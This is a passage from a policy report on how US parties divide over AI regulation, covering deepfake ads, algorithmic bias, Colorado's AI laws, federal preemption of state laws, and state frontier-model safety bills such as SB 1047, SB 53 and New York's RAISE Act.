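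The free speech objection has support from judges appointed by presidents of both parties. Mendez, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled against a law from a Democratic legislature, and Watters, a Barack Obama appointee, ruled against one from a Republican legislature. But the objection doesn't explain why Republicans in many states supported restrictions that Republicans in Washington opposed. Some of that difference comes from legal authority, since a state legislature can write a new law while the FEC has to work with the one Congress gave it. Fischer's preference for state action fits this explanation too, but the bills Fischer voted on would have given federal agencies the authority they lacked.

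Republicans now have a more obvious reason to oppose limits, because they buy most of the AI ads. That can't fully explain the votes of 2023 and 2024, when hardly anyone was spending money on such ads, although two of the best-known early examples came from the Republican National Committee and Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign. Republican legislators had also already written rules that could hurt their own side. In September 2026, Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat running for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, under a 2019 state law that the Texas Senate passed while he presided over it. Patrick's ads showed her in a football shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". His spokesperson called the video "obvious parody".

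## Discrimination by automated decisions and political bias in chatbots

The two parties often have different harms in mind when they talk about AI bias, unlike in the dispute over campaign deepfakes, where they had the same one in mind. Democrats who call AI biased usually mean that it treats women or racial minorities worse in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or arrests, while Republicans usually mean that chatbots lean left. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 55% of US adults were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, but we can't tell from such a question which kind of bias they had in mind.

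### A false match in Detroit

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision system treats a protected group, such as a race or a sex, worse without justification. A well-documented example is facial recognition software, which compares a face with a large collection of photos and picks out the closest matches. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after such a system wrongly matched him to blurry surveillance photos of a shop robbery, though he had not been there.

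Facial recognition software chooses people because they resemble the suspect, so a witness viewing a photo lineup can easily pick the same wrong person. In this case, a lineup had seemed to confirm the match. The detective didn't tell the magistrate in the warrant application how unreliable the match and the lineup were, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

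Evidence that facial recognition discriminates has to come from a pattern of errors, because a single false match could happen to anyone. Tests have found that even the best algorithms are likely to produce false matches for Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults. One cause is training data with very few examples of a group. Victoria Nourse, the commission's vice chair, listed seven known wrongful arrests, almost all of Black people. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, and there may well be more, because police rarely tell defendants they used the software.

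### From Biden's order to "woke AI"

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden treated discrimination as one of AI's main dangers. He directed the Justice Department to study the use of AI in policing, sentencing and parole, and the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office gave agencies until December to stop using any AI that affects people's rights unless they had checked it for disparities between groups.

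In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which shifted the federal concern about bias from discrimination to ideology.

Conservatives' best-known example of political bias in AI came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, in an attempt to correct discriminatory bias, but had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. It apologized and stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

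On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies may buy only language models that meet two standards, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and vendors can meet the neutrality standard partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

Few people would object to either standard in the abstract. But the order's main example of an ideology that distorts AI is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the offending concepts. Many Democrats use those concepts to explain why algorithmic discrimination happens. Senator Ed Markey, a sponsor of the AI Civil Rights Act, urged AI companies to resist the order.

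Some evidence supports the Republican complaint that chatbots lean left. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in leading models, though Republicans saw a stronger one. This supports the complaint more than the remedy, which lets an administration with its own politics decide what counts as neutral.

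Federal practice changed less than the language did. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's guidance but still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI, including systems that affect civil rights, before using it.

### The Civil Rights Commission on facial recognition

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights investigates discrimination and advises Congress and the president. It has eight members, and no more than four may belong to one party. In 2024 it was evenly split between conservatives and progressives, according to Gail Heriot, one of its conservative members.

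The members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights agreed unanimously in December 2023 to study how the Justice, Homeland Security and Housing departments use facial recognition. On July 12, 2024, they approved the report with seven votes in favor and Heriot abstaining (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, *Business Meeting*, 2024), so at least three of the four conservatives voted yes.

A majority also adopted findings and recommendations, which the members considered separately. This was more unusual, and Mondaire Jones, the Democrat who led the project, wrote that the commission had not done so in recent years as an evenly divided body. He particularly thanked Stephen Gilchrist, a Republican member who seconded the motion.

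Several of the recommendations would create firm duties:

- Congress should have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, test the algorithms sold to police and report error rates for each demographic group.
- Congress should let people harmed by misuse of the technology seek damages.
- Police should never treat a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, and should tell suspects when they have used one.
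- Agencies that use facial recognition should publish their policies and audit their own use.

These go further than the House task force's civil rights chapter, which included no right to damages. But the commission didn't recommend a ban, and its subject was narrower.

Seven members added their own statements, in which they gave quite different reasons for agreeing. Rochelle Garza, the Democratic chair, stressed false matches among people of color and immigrants. J. Christian Adams, a conservative, was more worried about what the government could do with software that worked. Adams supported testing for accuracy across demographic groups, but argued that better accuracy makes the technology more dangerous to political dissent. Perfect accuracy would resolve most of Garza's concern and add to Adams's, but both could support rules on testing and oversight.

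Their views were closest on public housing. Some local housing agencies had bought surveillance cameras with federal money and used the footage to punish tenants for minor violations, such as smoking in the wrong place. The Housing Department didn't track which agencies used facial recognition. Gilchrist and Jones both raised the tenants' lack of privacy when they presented the report, according to FedScoop's *Civil rights commission finds ‘concerning lack of federal oversight’ of facial recognition*.

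Gilchrist also accepted that errors are more common for people with darker skin, and quoted Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican, who had said at a 2019 hearing that the mistakes "disproportionately impact African-Americans". But Gilchrist thought that poor detective work was more often to blame for wrongful arrests than the software. (By March 2025 Jordan was investigating the other kind of bias, asking 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI.)

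Heriot abstained partly because the members had received the ten-page first draft of the findings only nine days before the vote. Heriot praised the choice of topic for not having "a clear left/right feel", but also objected to putting racial disparities ahead of overall accuracy, an objection that matters far beyond facial recognition.

### Accuracy, disparity and intent

US discrimination law covers two kinds of harm. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another, regardless of intent.

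Suppose hiring software recommends 50 of every 100 men for an interview and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under a federal rule of thumb, anything below 80% is evidence of disparate impact. The employer can still defend the software by showing that it measures something the job requires, unless the applicants can identify an equally good method that does less harm.

Conservatives object that groups can have different results for reasons other than discrimination, and that an employer who fears a lawsuit may adjust the results by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule for employment into law in 1991, so workers can still sue.

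Heriot illustrated the argument about accuracy with invented numbers. Out of every 10,000 matches, one system is wrong about 1 person of one race and 10 of another, while a second system is wrong about 3,000 and 2,000. The disparity is 10 to 1 in the first system and only 3 to 2 in the second, but people of both races should prefer the first because it makes far fewer errors about both.

Heriot is right that a ratio alone is a poor way to choose a system, but the commission's majority hadn't proposed using a ratio alone. It wanted minimum accuracy as well as error rates for each group. Heriot also thought that engineers should try to remove the disparities. In practice, a buyer is more likely to be choosing between systems of similar accuracy, and then a smaller disparity is a good reason to prefer one.

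The civil rights side's main reply is that a law against deliberate discrimination would miss much of the harm, because software has no intentions and its developers may not know that it disadvantages anyone. Javier Mabrey, a Democrat in the Colorado House, complained that "black boxes" decide who gets hired or housed, and that even the companies behind them sometimes don't know how they work. This is a strong argument for testing the software's results but a weaker one for penalizing every difference that a test finds, which is why the employer's defense matters.

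Texas Republicans have accepted a ban on intentional discrimination using AI. The 2025 Texas law that prohibits AI designed to encourage self-harm also prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, and a victim would find intent very hard to prove. Still, the law shows that Republicans who oppose disparate-impact rules can still accept other rules against biased AI.

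### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried the broader approach first. Its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or other necessities. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a copy of the act marked up by the software trade group BSA, shows that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination included any unlawful "differential treatment or impact". Democratic senators argued that automated decisions had already proved biased in hiring, housing, finance and health coverage, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

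All the main sponsors were Democrats, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Bill Detail*. Its *House and Senate Votes for Bill* shows that in the House committee that considered the bill, seven of eight Democrats voted yes and all three Republicans voted no. The gap in support between the parties was 88 percentage points, though only 11 people voted.

Democrats soon had doubts too. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis and two other Democrats, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, then promised in a letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns.

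Legislators failed to agree on changes in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. They postponed the start from February 2026 to June 30, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, mainly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. (The White House had already singled out the law in an order against state AI rules.)

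A working group appointed by Polis then produced a replacement, which passed in less than two weeks.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when automated technology influences an important decision |
| Other duties | Annual impact assessments, risk management, reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Record-keeping; after an unfavorable decision, an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review |
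| Votes | 7–4 in a House committee, with no Republican in favor | 57–6 in the House, 34–1 in the Senate |

*Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (KUNC, 2026) reports the vote totals. Republicans held 22 of the 65 House seats and 12 of the 35 Senate seats, so at least 14 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators voted yes, a majority of the party in each chamber. The replacement therefore had support from both parties, while the 2024 committee vote split almost entirely along party lines.

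Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the Senate, told CBS News that the 2024 law would have had "a chilling effect" on attracting technology companies. Her objection was economic. She didn't deny that AI can discriminate, and she praised the replacement. Rodriguez conceded that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and said "everybody lost and everybody won" in the compromise.

The Democrats lost the part of Colorado's AI Act aimed most directly at discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the new rights as disclosure, explanation, correction and review. These rights help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they do much less to expose disparate impact, because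 a rejected woman learns why the software rejected her but not how it treated other applicants.

Labor and consumer groups still called the replacement "a good first step". Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Mabrey voted for it but wanted people to be able to sue for themselves. As of early December 2026, neither law had taken effect. The replacement is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

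### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and cities about both bias and safety before most of these disputes began. It covered 524 officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Republicans made up 57% of the combined sample and Democrats 36%.

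The officials rated each proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers estimated how support changed with party, controlling for factors such as age, education and the kind of place each official served. They coded Democrats as 0, independents and others as 1, and Republicans as 2. A negative coefficient means support fell with each step from Democrat to Republican.

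| Proposal | Officials in favor | Coefficient for party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring and promotion | 52% | −0.386 | −0.561 to −0.211 |
| Stricter rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 55% | −0.397 | −0.576 to −0.219 |
| Rules to ensure that AI is safe, robust and fair | 72% | −0.307 | −0.446 to −0.168 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 64% | −0.363 | −0.473 to −0.252 |
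| Universal basic income | 24% | −0.859 | −1.015 to −0.703 |

Democrats and Republicans are two steps apart, so the estimated difference between them on bias audits is about 0.77 points, or roughly three-quarters of the distance between neutral and "somewhat agree". On safety rules it is about 0.61. The two bias proposals look slightly more partisan than the safety proposal, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The safety proposal also included the word "fair", so it didn't test views on safety alone. The parties differed much more over a universal basic income than over any of these proposals.

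Officials' support differed significantly by party on 13 of the 15 specific proposals. The exceptions were stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of officials supported, and a ban on police use of facial recognition, which more officials opposed than supported. This fits the commission's experience, but each official rated only five of the 15 proposals and Hatz and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, so they could have missed a small party difference.

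Support for regulating AI in general rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023 among Republican officials, and from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials. The party gap halved, from 32 points to 16. These figures are dated, because the officials answered before Biden's executive order on AI and before Republican leaders began campaigning against "woke AI".

### Safety and fairness as separate goals

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the two goals more clearly. In March 2024 they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate how important various features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). One feature was preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content, and another was reducing bias to ensure "fairness and equity" across groups.

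Americans valued safety (5.65 on average) and bias reduction (5.54) almost equally, while Germans gave safety 5.29 and bias reduction 4.75. The least popular of the four features in both countries was an AI that promotes an ideal picture of society, which Americans gave 4.55. Critics of "woke AI" accuse companies of building something close to this.

Americans rated reducing bias 0.11 points less important for each step toward conservative on a seven-point ideology scale, a difference of about two-thirds of a point between the most liberal and most conservative respondents. The estimate for safety was 0.04 per step and was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that fairness divides Americans by ideology more than safety does. However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't test whether the two estimates differed, and the word "equity" may have put some conservatives off.

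Supporting the Democrats made no significant difference to how people rated either goal once the researchers had accounted for ideology. The parties may still have disagreed, because ideology and party overlap heavily. With both held constant, women rated reducing bias about half a point higher than men did. That gap was nearly as large as the one between the two ends of the ideological scale.

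## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Colorado's 2024 AI law could have become unenforceable before it took effect. The ban exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it included no federal rules to replace the ones it would have blocked.

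The dispute over preemption is more about who should regulate AI than about what harm AI does, and the sharpest split has been among Republicans. President Trump and House Republican leaders wanted to stop states from regulating AI, while many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators wanted to keep their states' laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22, 2025. No Democrat voted for it and only two Republicans voted against it, so the party gap was 99 points. But members were voting on taxes, health care and border security, in a bill of more than a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, later said she hadn't known the bill contained the AI ban and would have voted no if she had.

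Republicans chose a budget bill because senators can't filibuster one. But each provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws doesn't obviously do that. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to rewrite the ban to fit the Senate's rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Under the new text, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains.

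States could in theory have turned down the money. But some Republican senators worried about risking popular internet grants, and others thought their states already had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). One of those states was Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Tennessee's Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws didn't burden AI too heavily. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She listed bills on privacy and AI that Congress had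 failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead.

Blackburn then sponsored an amendment with Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington and Republican Susan Collins of Maine to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted it 99–1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

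All 47 Senate Democrats and 52 of the 53 Senate Republicans voted to remove the ban on state AI regulation, a party gap of about 2 points. Less than six weeks earlier, the gap had been 99 points on a House budget bill that contained a very similar ban. Republican opinion can't have changed that much in that time. The House vote mostly reflected support for the rest of the bill, and the Senate vote came after the ban's supporters had already lost.

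Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. He conceded that many senators didn't want to vote on the question at all, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. After Blackburn left the deal, senators who still favored the ban had very little to gain by voting to keep it, and doing so would have given future opponents something to use against them in an election. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it, and he opposed the whole budget bill, so his vote is hard to read as support for the ban.

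Cruz also said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. If he was right about the votes, at least half the Senate would have accepted a five-year ban hours before 99 senators rejected a ten-year one. Cruz had an obvious reason to say so, and he withdrew the compromise instead of putting it to a vote. But his claim isn't far-fetched, because Republicans could have lost three of their own senators and still passed it with the vice president's vote.

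In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the Senate had come together to protect good state consumer laws. That describes the Democrats' position better than Blackburn's later one. In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft federal framework, the Trump America AI Act, that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

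Blackburn hadn't necessarily changed her mind. In 2025 she had said that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. So at least one of the 99 votes was against preempting state laws without replacing them, not against preemption itself.

### The arguments for and against state laws

Supporters of preemption have a strong argument that the strictest state can end up setting rules for people who never elected its legislators. A developer sells a model in all fifty states and can't easily train a separate version for each. The argument is stronger for rules on how companies build and test models than for rules on how people use them, because an employer in Denver can follow a Colorado hiring law without changing anything for applicants in Texas.

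The White House combined that argument with one about competition from China, and asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI would raise productivity.

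Supporters of preemption also tend to overstate how many state laws exist. In the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*, Adam Thierer defended the Blackburn–Cruz compromise as an answer to a "patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws". Most of those were only bills. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Even 131 laws create a real compliance problem for a company, though many of them cover subjects that don't concern it.

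Not all AI companies wanted the ten-year ban. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state rules, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly opposed the ban that June as too blunt.

Republican governors mostly based their arguments on their states' authority and their own records. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organized a letter against the ban from 17 Republican governors, and called the ban's removal a "monumental win for Republican Governors". Forty attorneys general from both parties had also written to Congress against it in May. When Cruz listed those who "hated the moratorium", he named China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He left out the many Republican officials who had opposed it, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out, and so made a dispute within his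 party sound like one between the parties.

Child safety groups had the simplest argument against the ban. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She wrote that without federal action the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Her letter is persuasive against a ban that leaves no rules at all, but less so against a federal law that replaces state rules with equally strong ones or leaves child safety to the states. Most later proposals left child safety to the states.

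### The defense bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again that fall to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the idea in November 2025. Members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose using the bill to revive a "sweeping moratorium", and to oppose an executive order the White House was reportedly preparing (Office of Congresswoman Matsui, 2025). In December, negotiators left preemption of state laws out of the final bill.

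Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14365, on December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out a few days earlier. Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money they would have left after paying for new networks. Cruz had tried to use broadband grants in much the same way, but Trump didn't need a vote in Congress.

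The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would not preempt state child safety laws. That exception applied only to the draft law, so it didn't bar the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law, although the department's best-known intervention was against Colorado's law on discrimination.

The White House published its proposal on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the *development* of AI, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The proposal was considerably narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would also have covered many laws on how companies and governments use AI.

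### One bill, two names and three versions

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, joined by two more members from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had chaired the House task force that recommended only a study of preemption. The new draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have new federal safety duties.

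Congresswoman Lori Trahan presented the act as raising state laws to the federal level rather than abolishing them. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the act would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. Preemption would end after three years, which would force Congress to revisit the subject.

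The bill's text didn't distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it, though, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bill could displace all three safety laws. The federal version would also have exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue from every duty for frontier developers, which the California and New York laws don't do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

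The draft would have overridden more of two California laws. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt this law because it covers small and open-source developers as well as large ones. The other requires large AI services to mark images, audio and video that their systems generate. The draft would have replaced part of that requirement with voluntary standards.

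Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, labor and civil society groups also opposed it, for different reasons. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts to press Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because of its "sweeping preemption".

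The sponsors then took the parts about frontier models out of the draft and introduced them on July 23 as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The preemption was much narrower. In the text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risks:

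- what developers must disclose about the risks and how they manage them;
- audits and other checks by outsiders;
- reports of safety incidents to the government.

States could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. The clause would not have affected Colorado's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing state laws.

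The July bill was less favorable to the states in two respects. It dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would have been permanent unless Congress changed it. The preemption clause also protected all developers and owners of AI models, while the federal duties applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a smaller developer built a dangerous model, a state couldn't have required it to disclose the risk, and the bill gave the federal government no power to do so either.

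The digital rights group Public Knowledge backed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged the improvement but still wanted changes. The narrower clause was also less useful to the industry, since most state AI laws don't address catastrophic risk.

On November 19, 2026, in an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, Trahan proposed replacing the ceiling on state laws with "floor preemption". Federal rules would be a minimum, and any state law that protects people more would remain in force.

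| Proposal | State laws it would displace | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws on AI and automated decisions, for ten years | None |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | Similar laws, in states that take the broadband money | None |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Fewer, with exceptions for children and artists, for five years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Yes |
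| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers about catastrophic risk, in three areas, with no time limit | Yes |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Yes |

By the end of November Trahan had released only the outline, so the bill formally before the House committee still had the July clause. That bill will expire in January with the current Congress, and its supporters are likely to reintroduce the revised version.

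California's proposals show how a floor and a ceiling would differ in practice. In November, state officials proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July clause would probably have blocked the monitors, because it covered outside checks on developers. It might not have blocked the shutdowns, which don't fit easily into any of the three areas. Under a floor, California could require both if they count as more protective than the federal rules.

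The best objection to a federal floor is that developers would have to meet the federal standard and then check every state for stricter rules, which is the problem preemption was supposed to solve. A floor could still slightly reduce the number of state laws, since some legislators might be satisfied with a good federal minimum.

### How a poll question could change the answer

A pollster could accurately describe the July clause either as creating a single national safety standard or as stopping California from enforcing its own safety law. A voter who wants strict AI rules could easily support the clause under the first description and oppose it under the second, and a voter who dislikes regulation could do the reverse.

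Which party shows more support could also change with the question, as it did between AIPI's two questions on federal oversight in June 2026. Answers about preemption seem at least as sensitive to wording, because they combine people's views of AI with their views of the federal government, which often depend on who is president. A question that mentions Trump's order would also signal where a party leader stands. A party gap on preemption is therefore hard to interpret unless the pollster has tried more than one wording and told people what would replace the state laws.

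Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November 2026. General polls like this one don't show whether voters who care about AI want Congress to act, their state to act, or both.

### What the 2026 election changed

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would push an AI bill through in the weeks before the new Congress takes over. The possible bills included the FRONTIER Act, which then still had its July clause, and one that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was reportedly negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

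From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers, so Republicans will have almost no way to pass a broad ban like the one in the 2025 budget bill. Trahan published the revised outline 16 days after the election. The most likely reason for the change is that Democrats would no longer have to offer a ceiling to get a bill through the House, although attacks on the June draft had already given her a reason to reconsider.

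Two other Democratic-led bills on frontier models appeared in early December, one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". So far the shift is limited to Democrats and a few Republicans. To become law, a bill that sets only minimum standards will probably still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent more than a year trying to limit state regulation of AI.

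If neither side passes its bill, the state laws stay in force. Rijo expects them to survive and probably multiply. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but thinks it could still lead to a federal standard.

Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In 2025, much of the effective resistance to preemption came from Republicans defending Republican states' laws. With fewer Republican governors and more Democratic legislatures writing AI rules, support for the next attempt at preemption may follow party lines more closely than it did last time.

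## Catastrophic risk and loss of human control

The preemption bills of 2026 mainly targeted state laws on frontier models. Supporters of those laws fear that someone could use such a model to kill many people, for instance by designing a pathogen, or that its developers could lose control of it. The House task force's 2024 report had no chapter on either danger. By 2026, members of Congress were writing rival bills about both, and President Trump had called AI takeover a hoax.

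Legislators from both parties have sponsored bills to test AI models and to report accidents with them. Far fewer Republicans want the government to decide whether a company may release one.

### Three state bills

California legislators passed the first major bill on the subject, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Two more state bills followed in 2025.

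| Bill | Main duties for developers | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Follow a written safety plan; be able to shut the model down; hire outside auditors; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 48–16 in the Assembly | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days; don't punish whistleblowers | 29–8 in the Senate | Signed in September 2025 |
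| New York RAISE Act | Follow a written safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 58–1 in the Senate, 119–22 in the Assembly | Signed in December 2025, with amendments |

Many Democrats were uneasy about SB 1047. At least 14 of the 62 Democrats in the Assembly voted no or didn't vote. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Ami Bera of the House task force, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill put hypothetical disasters ahead of harms that AI was already causing. Newsom instead objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and might give the public a false sense of security.

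A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same Democratic sponsor, Scott Wiener. It left out the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The largest developers must publish and follow their safety plans or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even this milder bill seems to have split the state senate largely along party lines. The vote was 29–8 in a chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans.

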